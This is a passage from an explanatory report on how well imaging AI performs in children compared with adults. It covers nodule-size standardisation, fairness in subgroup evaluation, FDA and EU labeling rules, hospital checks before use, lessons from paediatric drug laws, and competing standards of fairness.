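| FlyerScan, which uses features designed by hand | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| MONAI, which uses deep learning | 95.5% | 53.1% |

The children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm, compared with 11.0 mm in adults, and the researchers attributed the lower sensitivity to this difference.

Salman and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial Siemens program for detecting lung nodules on 30 patients aged 12 to 18. On 1 mm slices, it found 39% of all nodules, and 68% when the team excluded nodules below the software's size limit. Reported sensitivities in adults range from 68% to 100%. "AI primed for pulmonary nodule detection in adults, falls short", in *Health Imaging*, quotes the team as writing that no commercial nodule software was intended for children.

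Leaving out the smallest nodules shows that size matters, but it doesn't compare like with like, because the remaining nodules may still be smaller than the adults'. Standardisation does this better. Suppose a model detects 50% of small nodules and 95% of large ones at every age:

| | Sensitivity at any age | Share of adults' nodules | Share of children's nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nodules | 50% | 20% | 80% |
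| Large nodules | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Overall sensitivity | | 86% | 59% |

Overall sensitivity is 27 points lower in children, even though the model detects nodules of a given size equally well in patients of any age.

To find out whether a real gap is like this, testers calculate the sensitivity they would expect in children if the model did as well on them as on adults with nodules of the same size:

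$$\text{expected sensitivity} = \sum_v (\text{share of children's nodules of size } v) \times (\text{adults' sensitivity at size } v)$$

They then compare this estimate with the model's actual sensitivity in children. Suppose the model detects 35% of small nodules and 95% of large ones in children, for an overall sensitivity of 47%. The total gap with adults is 39 percentage points. Differences in nodule size explain 27 points (86% down to 59%), and the other 12 arise because the model detects small nodules less often in children than in adults.

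The result depends on which group's mix of nodule sizes the testers use. Weighting the children's results to the adults' mix would give 83%, only 3 points below the adult figure, because adults have few of the small nodules on which the model does badly. The children's mix is the right one for a claim about children.

The published figures allow a rough check of Hardie's explanation. MONAI missed 4.5% of adults' nodules and 46.9% of children's. Suppose a fifth of the adult nodules were as small as the children's. Even if these included every adult miss, MONAI would have missed 22.5% of them, less than half the children's rate. Size could explain the whole difference only if fewer than about one in ten adult nodules were that small, which seems doubtful because the adult sizes varied widely. FlyerScan missed 16.1% of nodules in adults and 31.6% in children, a difference that size could fully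 explain even if half of the adult nodules were that small. MONAI probably had some other problem with children as well, but only results by size could confirm it.

Comparing the model with human readers is another way to check whether children's cases are harder. In the Duke thyroid study, radiologists correctly cleared 79.9% of children's benign lumps, while the model cleared 36.1%. But the radiologists also caught fewer malignant lumps (58.3% against 87.5%), so part of the difference may come from different thresholds for calling a lump malignant.

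Even if nodule size explains the gap between children and adults, a missed nodule is no less harmful to the child. In *Pediatric pulmonary nodules*, Tanimoto, Morin and colleagues (2025) explain that even tiny nodules are suspicious in a child with cancer. Finding one can change the cancer's stage and treatment. Surgeons often remove lung metastases in children, particularly from osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, and finding every nodule can be important for planning the operation. Software that ignores very small nodules may suit adults but not these children.

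Most tiny nodules in otherwise healthy children, however, are harmless. Tanimoto and colleagues cite studies of children scanned after injuries, in which 33 to 38% had at least one nodule and the nodules averaged about 3 mm. They propose skipping follow-up scans for nodules up to 6 mm in children without cancer. Missing a nodule of the same size can therefore be serious in a cancer clinic but unimportant in an emergency department, so testers should report sensitivity by nodule size and by the reason for the scan.

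The main remedy is to train the software on more small nodules. Tanimoto and colleagues knew of no nodule detection system trained on children, and they found no collection of children's lung nodules in one of the largest public archives of cancer images. Until such a collection exists, a hospital can at least tell its radiologists the nodule size below which the software is unreliable.

### Why the best possible model may not score equally

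Standardisation is a simple case of a more general method. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will generally score better in some groups than in others.

In an invented example, a model gives every patient exactly the right risk of disease and flags anyone above 50%. Among 300 adults, 200 have a risk of 5% and 100 have a risk of 90%. Among 300 children, whose images are less clear, 200 have a risk of 20% and 100 have a risk of 60%. Each group has 100 sick patients, and the model flags 90 of the sick adults and 60 of the sick children. Its sensitivity is therefore 90% in adults and 60% in children, and its specificity is 95% in adults and 80% in children. No other model could predict better from the same images,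 and a threshold low enough to catch the other 40 sick children would flag every child.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend a weighted comparison alongside the usual results by group. Testers choose a characteristic that might explain the gap, such as nodule size, and weight all patients so that its distribution matches the group's. They then calculate

$$T_a = \text{actual performance in group } a - \text{weighted performance of all patients}$$

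If $T_a$ is close to zero, the chosen characteristic accounts for the difference between the group and everyone else. Otherwise, some of the difference has another source.

Whether weighting can explain a gap between results in children and adults depends on how the groups differ. If the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, sensitivity and specificity should be equal without any weighting, provided the model doesn't use group membership. If children and adults have different mixes of images but a given image indicates the same chance of disease at any age, weighting by the image's features can explain the gap. If the disease looks different in children, as is likely for many diseases in infants, neither explanation is enough.

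The method also can't distinguish unavoidable errors from those caused by poor training, and this matters for children. A model might detect only half of small nodules at every age because its adult training data had so few of them. Weighting by size would then explain the whole gap between children and adults, even though better training might have closed much of it.

Second, the groups must overlap, which is also a requirement when testers borrow adult results, so the method suits teenagers better than infants. Pfohl and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and US census records, and they assume that the labels are accurate and the data represent the target population.

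### Different machines and settings

A gap may also arise because hospitals image children differently. The best check is to image the same patients in two ways. AuntMinnie's *Caution needed when using LDCT with CAD systems for kids* describes a later study by Hardie's team, in which 73 patients aged 4 to 20 had two chest CTs during one visit, one at the standard radiation dose (1.77 millisieverts) and one at a low dose (0.32). Both FlyerScan and MONAI were less sensitive to small nodules at the low dose, according to HealthDay's *Sensitivity Reduced on Low-Dose Pediatric CT Scans for Small Lung Nodules* (2024). Because both scans were of the same patients, neither age nor nodule size can explain the difference.

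Salman's team got a different result for the Siemens program. When they simulated lower doses from their 30 patients' original scans, sensitivity stayed between 24% and 27%, even at a quarter of the dose. The results may differ for several reasons. The program already missed about three-quarters of the nodules, so its sensitivity could not fall as far. The real low-dose scans also used only 18% of the standard dose, and simulated noise may not reproduce everything that changes in a real scan.

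CT slice thickness made a clearer difference. The Siemens program found 26% of nodules on 3 mm slices and 39% on 1 mm slices from the same patients. With the smallest nodules left out, the figures were 49% and 68%. A hospital that already stores thinner slices could use them without rescanning patients.

When testers can't image patients twice, they can compare children with adults from the same hospital, machine and X-ray view. Combining data from several hospitals can create a gap between groups that exists in none of them. Lotfinia and colleagues found that AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of 117 models when they pooled all the hospitals, but in no models when they looked separately at the two hospitals that recorded race. Testers can't compare children with adults this way in the invented test set, because no hospital supplied images of both.

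The pneumothorax results from South Korea show how to separate the effects of age and X-ray view. The software did worse on front-to-back radiographs, which are usual for patients who can't stand, and on children aged 2 or under. The published rates for the first six months imply that it missed four of 21 pneumothoraces on front-to-back views and four of eight in the youngest children. If all eight of those children had front-to-back views, as they probably did, every case missed on that view was in a young child, and the software found all 13 pneumothoraces on that view in older patients. This suggests that age rather than the view explains the worse results, though the number of cases is very small.

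### Unfamiliar anatomy

If a gap between children and adults remains after the other checks, the model may be misreading children's anatomy. The location of false alarms is often the first clue, so testers can have a radiologist mark what the model responded to in each one, such as the thymus or a growth plate. If the false alarms cluster on one normal structure, that is good evidence of misreading, because random errors would be more scattered.

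The same confusion can cause missed cases. One of the programs for measuring vertebrae found 80% of children's spinal fractures overall but only 46% of the mild ones. Laborie and colleagues report that the researchers attributed this to the software's difficulty distinguishing mild fractures from the slight wedge shape that is normal in children.

A stronger check is to train the same kind of network with and without children's images and test both versions on the same children, as Liu and colleagues did for organs on CT. Rajaraman and colleagues (2023) did this for outlining lungs on chest radiographs. In children under 2, the Dice score was 0.93 after training on children's images and 0.64 to 0.88 after training that included adults' images. From age 2, training on children's images made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if unfamiliar anatomy caused the lower scores, but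 the test included only 11 radiographs from children under 2.

Retraining can also teach a model things unrelated to anatomy. Chatterjee and colleagues improved the Dice score for children's adrenal glands by 47 to 66% by training on children's scans. Their training and test scans came from the same public collection, so some of the gain may have come from learning how that collection's experts draw outlines. Retraining a second copy of the model on adult scans from the same hospitals, labeled by the same experts, would show how much of the gain came from this.

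Retraining a model on children alone can make it worse in adults. When Bermudez and colleagues (2020) did this with a program that outlines brain structures, its Dice score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 in young children but fell from 0.715 to 0.698 in adults. Training on both groups together gave 0.89 in children and 0.704 in adults. A developer whose product serves both groups would probably accept that compromise, but would need to test the new version in both.

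A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product, but if the errors are concentrated in one finding or age group, it can stop using the software for that finding or group. Shin and colleagues got better results this way in the first South Korean test. However, this helps only the patients who remain, and the youngest children still have no tool that works for them.

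## Wording the claim and meeting the rules

Once testers know how a tool performed in children, they have to describe the result in words that hospitals will rely on. The table gives the strongest statement each kind of evidence supports. The figures in the last two rows are invented.

| Evidence in children | Strongest statement | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Tested in adults only. Performance in patients under 18 is unknown." | Any figure for children |
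| A handful (6 of 10 sick children detected) | "Detected 6 of 10 sick children at one hospital (95% confidence interval 31 to 83%)." | "Works in children" or "as accurate as in adults" |
| An adequate sample at one hospital (167 of 196) | "Sensitivity was 85% (80 to 89%) in children aged 2 to 17 at hospital C." | The same figure at other hospitals, or in infants |
| Adequate samples at several hospitals (500 of 588 at three) | "Sensitivity was 85% (82 to 88%) in children aged 2 to 17 at three general hospitals. Similar hospitals can expect similar results." | A guarantee for any one hospital, or a claim about infants |

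"Adequate" here means enough children to reach the margin of error that the testers chose in advance, such as 196 sick children for a margin of about 5 percentage points. Each age band that the claim singles out must meet this standard. A claim about "children aged 2 to 17" is weak if nearly all the children tested were teenagers.

An adequate sample makes the performance figure reliable, but the tool may still perform poorly. If it detects 118 of 196 sick children, the testers can state confidently that it misses about 40% of sick children.

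Even the last row supports only an expectation about other hospitals. The false alarm rates in the South Korean and German chest X-ray tests were so different that a third hospital could not have predicted its own rate from either.

### Rewriting "accurate in patients of all ages"

Suppose the developer of the model in the invented test of 1,000 radiographs calls it "accurate in patients of all ages", citing its overall sensitivity of 88.8%. The word "accurate" doesn't tell a doctor how many sick patients the model misses, and "all ages" includes infants, although the test had only two infants with the finding. A version that matches the evidence is longer:

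> In adults at two hospitals, the model flagged 216 of the 240 radiographs with the finding (sensitivity 90%, 95% confidence interval 86 to 93%) and did not flag 648 of the 720 without it (specificity 90%, 88 to 92%). In 40 children at a third hospital, it flagged 6 of the 10 with the finding (60%, 31 to 83%) and did not flag 24 of the 30 without it (80%, 63 to 90%). Sensitivity was lower in these children than in the adults, but the test cannot show whether age or the hospital was the reason. Only two of the children with the finding were under 2 years old. The model is intended for patients aged 18 or over.

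That suits a manual or a published paper. A product page has less room, but could still include this: "For patients aged 18 or over. In a small test, the model missed 4 of 10 sick children."

The model's sensitivity was significantly lower in these children than in the adults, and doctors need to know this. The developer might prefer to write that performance in children "has not been established", but that would hide the result. The wording would be fair if the test had included no children.

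Other common phrases can mislead in the same way. "Tested in patients aged 1 to 94" is true if the test included a single one-year-old, so the developer should give the number of patients with and without the finding in each age band. "No significant difference in specificity between children and adults" is also true of this test, but the developer should give the confidence interval in the same sentence.

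### Age limits and warnings

In the United States, a device's indications for use state its purpose and the patients it is meant for. Using it on anyone else is off-label. The lower age limit should match the youngest age band with enough evidence. If a test set has plenty of adolescents but few younger children, the limit should be 12, even though an 11-year-old's chest is not very different from a 12-year-old's.

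Some tools need a separate limit for each finding. After a result like the first South Korean one, a manufacturer could restrict the heart-size finding to adults and offer the other findings from age 3, if new cases confirm the results. A few devices also define their patients by weight or height, which may make more sense than age when body size is the problem.

Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that software may replace human readers in screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but only for people aged 15 or over. Even for this age group, WHO calls the recommendation conditional and the certainty of the evidence low.

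WHO (2022) repeated the limit in a guideline on children and adolescents, and WHO (2025) still marked it as "maintained" in a guideline on tuberculosis and related conditions. The second edition of the WHO guideline on diagnosis adds new tests and sample types, but its summary mentions no change to computer reading.

An age limit printed in a manual won't stop the software from analyzing a child's X-ray. Image files normally include the patient's date of birth or age, so a hospital can set its system to send the software only images of eligible patients. Images without an age should go only to a human reader.

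If the hospital allows use in children, a warning should tell the doctor what to do, as in "In children under 3, this software missed about half of collapsed lungs, so do not rely on a negative result." "Use with caution in pediatric patients" is too vague to act on. The warning also works better on the screen beside the result than in a manual that few radiologists open.

### How manufacturers label their devices

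In practice, most labels don't mention age. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, analyzed the indications for use of 948 AI devices on the FDA's list as of November 2024. About three-quarters were for radiology.

| Patients named in the indications | All devices | Radiology devices |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of age | 565 | 457 |
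| Adults | 272 | 164 |
| "All ages", or adults and children without an age range | 102 | 93 |
| Specific ages under 18 | 42 | 18 |

(Thirty-five devices appear in both the second and fourth rows because their indications cover adults and children. Two devices for use in fetuses appear in neither.)

Only 22 of the 948 labels gave both a lower and an upper age limit in numbers. Five devices were for children only, and the first reached the market in 2020.

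The word "pediatric" is also confusing because the FDA applies it to device patients under 22. By that definition, 116 devices had indications that included pediatric patients, but 74 were for people aged 18 or over. A hospital should therefore ask for the ages in years.

In an earlier study of the evidence behind the labels, *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) read the approval documents of 876 devices authorized by March 2024 and found 149 labeled for use in patients under 18. This is far more than the 42 in the table, evidently because they included vague labels such as "all ages". The table's 42 and 102 devices add up to 144, close to their figure.

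Of the 149 devices, 28 had test data that included children and 22 had test data from adults only. For the other 99, the documents didn't show whether children were included, usually because they gave no ages. Boston Children's Hospital summarized this as only one in five devices having used children's data, but that counts all 99 unclear devices as having used none. The true share could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the 99 included children, to 85%, if they all did. Even the 28 may not be strong evidence, since a device needed only one child in its test data to be included in that group.

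The 22 devices tested only on adults are harder to explain. Nelson, Zeng and colleagues (2023) state in *The Need for Informed Use of AI-Enabled Devices in Pediatric Patients* that performance data must support a device's indications, and infer that a device indicated for adults and children has been shown to work in both. The figures from Brewster and colleagues suggest that doctors shouldn't assume this. Formal extrapolation from adult data can explain at most three of the 22, because 146 of the 149 devices came through the 510(k) process, which the FDA's extrapolation guidance doesn't cover. Some manufacturers may have tested their devices on children and left the results out of the public documents.

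Manufacturers may also have a reason to keep labels vague. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to review devices labeled for specific ages under 18, compared with 134 days for other devices and 107 days for those labeled for all ages. They suggest that reviewers may expect more evidence for children. But the difference between 162 and 134 days was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the type of device may explain some of it. Nearly a third of the devices for children were for neurology, where reviews generally take longer than in radiology.

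Requiring every label to mention children might not lead to more testing. *Study*, a news report on these findings (Craven, 2026), quotes an editorial in which Hunter and colleagues warn that manufacturers might simply write "not indicated for pediatric use". That would at least be clearer than saying nothing, but a more useful label would also state whether the tool had performed poorly in children or had not been tested on them.

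These counts are already dated. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gives a total of about 1,450 authorized AI devices, so the 948 make up about two-thirds of the current list.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's most relevant document is a draft. In FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued that January, the agency recommends what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell an AI device. Several of its recommendations bear directly on children:

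- Manufacturers should give every performance figure with a confidence interval.
- They should report results by patient characteristics, including age and disease severity, as well as by hospital and type of equipment.
- If users can choose between several thresholds, manufacturers should report results by patient group at each one.
- The label should describe all known limitations, such as having only a few patients with a rare form of the disease in the training data.
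- Manufacturers should explain how the test data represent the intended patients, and justify using data that lack important patient characteristics.

The FDA warns in the draft that poor results in a group may narrow the range of patients for whom it authorizes the device.

The FDA also considers data from a single site generally insufficient, and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. A manufacturer could follow this suggestion and still learn little about children. The invented test set, for example, covers three hospitals, but all the children came from one. Manufacturers should apply the advice to each age group they make a claim about.

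The sections on data and labeling set no minimum number of patients for any group. A manufacturer could follow the recommendation on subgroup results by reporting, with a confidence interval, that its AI detected disease in 6 of 10 sick children. The FDA might still refuse an indication for children on that evidence.

None of this binds manufacturers, because FDA guidance documents are recommendations. This one also isn't final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top-priority list on October 1, 2026, and aims to finish it within 12 months. The FDA does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

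Other changes could leave hospitals with less information. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent approach as somewhat deregulatory in certain cases, and notes that the government had considered exempting several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. An exempt device would have no 510(k) summary, the public document where a hospital can look for the ages of the patients tested.

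### European law and professional guidelines

The EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside body's approval, as most diagnostic imaging software does. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of those people. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

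These duties depend on the intended purpose the manufacturer declares. A tool sold for "patients of all ages" needs data from children, but one sold for adults doesn't, even if hospitals later use it on children. The Act also doesn't set a number for "sufficiently representative".

As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to confirm which date is in force before they plan a test.

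Researchers who publish a test have separate reporting guidelines. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging more broadly. Under TRIPOD+AI, which covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. STANDING Together, which covers datasets, recommends that their creators document which groups are present or missing, and that developers check performance in the groups most at risk of harm.

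For a test with few children, following these guidelines mostly means publishing a table like the earlier one, with counts and intervals for each age band. A paper can meet every item on a checklist and still have only ten sick children in its test set. Completing the checklist lets readers see that weakness but doesn't fix it.

*AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement from several international societies for paediatric radiology, calls for labels specific to children and for safety ratings modeled on the age ratings of films and video games. The societies want vendors to report performance by age, sex, ethnicity and region. If a tool doesn't perform consistently across these groups, they want the vendor to specify the groups in which hospitals can use it. They also suggest requiring manufacturers to renew their licenses periodically.

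These are expert opinions and haven't been tested as policies. A single safety rating could also hide the same differences as a single accuracy figure. For example, a tool might deserve a good rating for teenagers with a collapsed lung and a poor one for infants with pneumonia. The societies also list resampling and synthetic data as ways to deal with underrepresented groups, but neither adds real children to a test.

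### Checks before a hospital uses a tool on children

Because a label may be vague or omit information, a hospital has to find out for itself what evidence exists. Nelson and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who wants to use an adult chest X-ray tool on children. The indications for use in the FDA's 510(k) database mention adult and pediatric patients but give no ages, and neither the 510(k) summary nor the user manual helps. The manufacturer finally tells the doctor that the youngest patient in the test was 12, so the label covered infants without any evidence from them.

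A hospital could do the following:

1. Look up the indications for use, then search the 510(k) summary and the manual for the ages of the patients tested.
2. Ask the manufacturer how many children with and without the finding were in each age band, which hospitals they came from, and what threshold and software version the test used.
3. Run the software on past images of the hospital's own children and compare its results with the experts' diagnoses.
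4. Run a silent trial, in which the software analyzes new images but the staff treating the children don't see its results. The paediatric radiology societies recommend this or a test on past images as a pilot.
5. Introduce the tool only for the ages and findings that passed, and keep monitoring it.

A hospital should decide before step 3 what result would make it stop. For example, it could reject the software if it misses at least five of the first 20 sick children. If a quarter of children have the finding, this takes about 80 children. The chance of rejecting the software depends on its true sensitivity:

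| True sensitivity in the hospital's children | Chance of at least five misses in 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 60% | 95% |

This small check would almost always catch a tool as bad as the invented model appears to be in children, and would rarely reject a good one. But it would also pass most tools with a sensitivity of 80%. Passing is weak evidence of good performance. A tool that detects 16 of the 20 passes, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 58% to 92%. A hospital that needs more certainty has to test more children or combine its results with those of other hospitals.

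The result applies only to the version tested. The FDA can agree in advance to certain updates under a predetermined change control plan, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission. The hospital should record the version number and repeat the check in children after any update that could affect the results.

If the tool does badly, the hospital should tell the manufacturer and the FDA. *An FDA Guide on Indications for Use and Device Reporting* (2023) explains how to use the agency's reporting system for devices that don't perform as expected. A report should include the child's age, because a series of missed cases in infants is hard to notice without it.

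Local monitoring can also fail to detect missed cases. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a tuberculosis screening project in Manila that used X-ray software on people aged 15 or over, in line with the WHO limit. Staff initially set the threshold so that the software would refer about 35% of people for a sputum test, the same share as the radiologists had. They later raised it twice, partly to keep referrals manageable. Before the second increase, the software referred 326 of every 1,000 people and the project found 49 cases. Afterwards, it referred fewer than 250 and the project found 42.

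The higher threshold avoided at least 76 sputum tests per 1,000 people, but the project may have missed some cases as a result. The software's scores determined who had a sputum test, so these figures can't show how many people below the threshold had tuberculosis. A hospital using a tool on children can avoid this problem by having a radiologist regularly read a random sample of the images that the tool didn't flag, without seeing the tool's result.

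## Arguments over fairness to children

Neither US nor EU law requires a manufacturer that sells imaging software for adults to test it on children. Marla Sammer, a paediatric radiologist who chairs the American College of Radiology's group on AI in children, has argued since 2021 that Congress should require and reward such tests. Some doctors who also want more tools for children fear that new requirements could reduce the number available.

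### Why require tests in children

Children are already exposed to errors from AI tools made for adults. According to *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022), a guide from the American College of Radiology, only just over a quarter of children's CT scans take place in children's hospitals. The rest take place in hospitals that buy software mainly for adults. A doctor there who wants AI help with a child's scan often has only an adult tool, and nobody has measured the risk of using it on children.

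A manufacturer could reply that a doctor who uses the software outside its label takes responsibility for doing so, and that hospitals can test the software on their own patients. But each hospital would then have to repeat the same test. A precise test needs images of 784 children, as calculated earlier, so fifty hospitals would need images of 39,200 children to learn roughly what the manufacturer could learn from one test.

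Children also can't consent to an untested tool or lobby for a better one, but adults do lobby for them. Medtech Insight's *Radiology Groups* reports that the ACR and the Society for Pediatric Radiology urged a House of Representatives task force to address the lack of AI for children, and ACR members, including Sammer, have briefed the Congressional AI Caucus. However, this advocacy can't give manufacturers a larger market.

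The market argument is probably the strongest. Sammer lists the reasons companies avoid paediatric imaging: fewer customers, unclear payment for AI, little data, stricter research rules, and patients so varied that one product rarely suits them all. If children make up 4% of examinations and a test on children costs as much as a test on adults, the test on children costs 24 times as much per patient served. Erdman and colleagues conclude that a solution "will not arise naturally".

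Companies have made some progress without a mandate. In 2021, Sammer counted one product cleared for children among more than 100 imaging algorithms, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists want ‘immediate’ action to ensure AI is safe*. By 2024, 18 radiology devices specified ages under 18. The two counts used different methods, and 18 devices is still few after three years of rapid growth in AI devices.

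### What the drug laws achieved

Sammer and her co-authors want Congress to copy its approach to medicines. Doctors had long given children drugs tested only on adults, and the United States tried several remedies in turn:

| Year | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Pediatric Labeling Rule | Made companies review existing data and update the label if the data were sufficient |
| 1997 | FDA Modernization Act | Gave six more months of market exclusivity for studies the FDA had requested |
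| 2002 | Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act | Rewarded companies that chose to run trials in children |
| 2003 | Pediatric Research Equity Act | Made studies in children compulsory for new drugs, unless the FDA waived them |

According to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*, only a few well-designed studies followed the first measure. Similarly, a rule for AI that only required manufacturers to state what they already know would probably produce clearer labels but few new tests.

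The acts of 2002 and 2003 did much more. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* counts 768 products whose labels gained information about children between 2002 and 2019. The compulsory act alone accounted for 63%, the voluntary act alone for 21%, and both together for 16%. These figures don't show how many studies companies would have run anyway. *Persistent pharmacokinetic challenges to pediatric drug development* credits the combination of requirements and incentives.

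Some of the results surprised doctors. *Paediatric Rheumatology Fails to Meet Current Benchmarks* gives the example of etodolac, an anti-inflammatory drug. Children aged 6 to 16 needed about twice the recommended adult dose per kilogram of body weight.

But companies have been slow to comply. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of 222 required studies due by the end of 2024, companies completed 54 by the original deadline and 122 in all. Ten years after approval, an estimated 53% of the drugs had any information about children from these studies on their labels. The 2003 act forbids the FDA from fining companies for late studies, and by 2023 the agency had granted more than 700 extensions.

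Findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children also took longest to reach the label, at 8.3 years on average, though only seven drugs were in that group. Approvals for children took 5.7 years on average. Compulsory studies also covered some ages more than others, with adolescents eligible for 79% of them and newborns for 18%.

The comparison between drugs and AI is imperfect. A drug trial has to recruit children and expose them to a new substance, while a test of imaging software can use stored scans. The first South Korean test of chest X-ray software used three months of radiographs, whereas the compulsory drug studies were planned to last 5.6 years on average. But a similar delay would be worse for software, because a newer version would probably have replaced the one tested. Extra market exclusivity may also be a weaker reward for software, since competitors can develop a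 different model for the same task.

A mandate for new products would also leave old ones untested. Only a third of the drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines for children come in age-appropriate forms, largely because most of the listed drugs are too old for pediatric drug laws to cover. A similar AI law would not cover the roughly 1,450 devices already authorized unless Congress included them.

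### Why a general requirement could backfire

One objection is that an honest adult-only label misleads nobody. ACR (2023) wrote in a letter to the US Senate's health committee that manufacturers don't intend every tool for all patients, and that policies against bias should allow for deliberate limits. For example, a tool designed to detect prostate cancer has no use in children, and testing it on them would waste money.

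This is a good defense against the charge of deception, but most labels don't mention age. In the same letter, the ACR asks for easy-to-find statements on whether a tool has been tested in children, and in what age range. The two positions are compatible because manufacturers can disclose the limits of a test without having to extend it.

A second objection is that requirements add cost and delay. In Policywise's *Beyond the label*, Brandon Hunter, Kolaleh Eskandanian and Chester Koh support clear labels but say that most barriers to devices for children are financial, so they fear that companies will choose the "not indicated for pediatric use" label. They propose simpler routes to approval, evidence from routine care, smaller samples, and incentives like those for rare-disease drugs. The three lead a consortium that supports developers of children's devices, so they know the barriers well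 but also have an interest in more funding.

No AI mandate has been tried, so there is no direct evidence on whether one would reduce the number of tools for children. If a manufacturer changes a tool's label from "all ages" to "adults only" because it never tested the tool on children, children lose an unsupported claim. They would lose more if the tool worked for them and hospitals then switched it off.

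Smaller samples would save money but leave a tool's accuracy in children less certain. It would be better to share the cost of one well-labeled collection of children's images. If a neutral body held the collection and developers never trained on it, it could be used to test every product that detects the same finding.

Zapotoczny and colleagues also recommend public investment in shared data. For devices sold for all ages, they want the FDA to require or strongly encourage manufacturers to provide results in children or justify leaving children out. They would let some manufacturers collect part of the evidence after approval. This would avoid delaying the product for adults, but experience with the drug laws suggests that promises to collect evidence later need enforceable deadlines.

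A third objection is that testers can never measure performance in some groups as precisely as in adults. Suppose hospitals can find only 20 infants with a rare disease, and a regulator requires the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie entirely above 80%. The tool then has to detect the disease in all 20, because 19 out of 20 gives an interval starting at 76%. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would get a perfect score only 12% of the time, so the rule would usually reject a good tool. Regulators could accept wider intervals for rare diseases, as long as the label gave the numbers.

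The last objection concerns the privacy of children's images. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, from paediatric radiology societies, calls for treating children's data as highly sensitive because young children can't consent to its use or understand what a leak could mean. Removing a child's name may not prevent identification if the child has a rare disease and the record gives an age and a hospital. In the focus group study *Children and adolescents‘ views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, data privacy was also one of the main barriers to children and adolescents accepting AI.

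Privacy risks are a stronger reason for caution about public datasets than about testing, because hospitals can run the test themselves and share only the counts. Even then, a published row such as "1 of 2 infants detected" could identify a family if the disease is rare and the table names the hospital. Combining results for the rarest groups across several hospitals before publication would reduce that risk.

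### Protecting children from a tool or denying them its benefits

Restricting a tool to adults protects children from its errors but also denies them its benefits, and it can make their care worse. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact*, interviewed Sammer and the radiologist Joseph Cavallo about triage software, which moves scans with urgent findings up the reading queue. Sammer said no triage tools were available for children. Cavallo warned that software that flags only adults could push children with the same emergency further back in the queue.

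For example, suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan, and a child with bleeding in the skull is tenth in the queue. The child waits 90 minutes. If an adult-only tool moves three adults from behind the child to the front, the child waits 120 minutes, and an accuracy table for adults would not show the extra half hour. If the tool also ran on children and detected the bleed, the child would wait at most 30 minutes.

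Staff can also misread the absence of a flag. *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (Sammer, 2022) reports at least a couple of instances in which people assumed a child's unflagged scan was normal when the software had never analyzed it. These are anecdotes, but an on-screen label reading "not analyzed" would be a simple precaution.

Cavallo, Sammer and colleagues tested one triage tool cleared for adults on 1,996 head CT scans of children aged 6 to 17. Its sensitivity was 94.2% and its specificity 94.7%. The published rates imply that about 170 scans showed a bleed and that the tool flagged about 160 of these, plus nearly 100 scans without a bleed. For these ages, excluding children may well do more harm than including them. However, Sammer cautions that accuracy alone doesn't show whether patients get better care.

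The amount of evidence required should depend on what happens when the tool is wrong. If a triage tool misses a child's bleed but a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the child is no worse off than other unflagged patients, provided nobody takes the missing flag as reassurance. If software replaces the radiologist, the child could be sent home with an undiagnosed bleed. The ACR draws a similar distinction in its letter to the Senate, asking for the most rigorous review and monitoring of fully autonomous tools.

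Sammer argues that AI could help general radiologists read children's scans, given the severe shortage of paediatric radiologists. Hospitals with few such specialists have the most to gain from these tools, but they also have the greatest need for the tools to have been tested elsewhere, because a general radiologist is less likely than a specialist to notice when the software mistakes a healthy thymus for disease.

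The Seattle Business opinion piece *AI Is Here to Stay. Its Design Shouldn’t Leave Kids Behind* compares this dilemma with the debate over enrolling minors in covid-19 vaccine trials. It argues that children shouldn't be the first to try new technology or have to wait too long for it. One way to do this for imaging software is to run a silent trial that starts with older children.

### Four standards of fairness

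People who call for fairness to children can mean at least four things:

- Proportional numbers: children's share of the test set matches their share of the patients.
- Equal precision: the confidence interval is about as narrow for children as for adults.
- Equal performance: the tool is as accurate in children as in adults.
- A minimum standard: the tool is good enough in every group, even if it is better in some.

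These standards can conflict. In the invented results below, children make up 4% of the patients with the disease, and the minimum standard requires the entire confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 80%.

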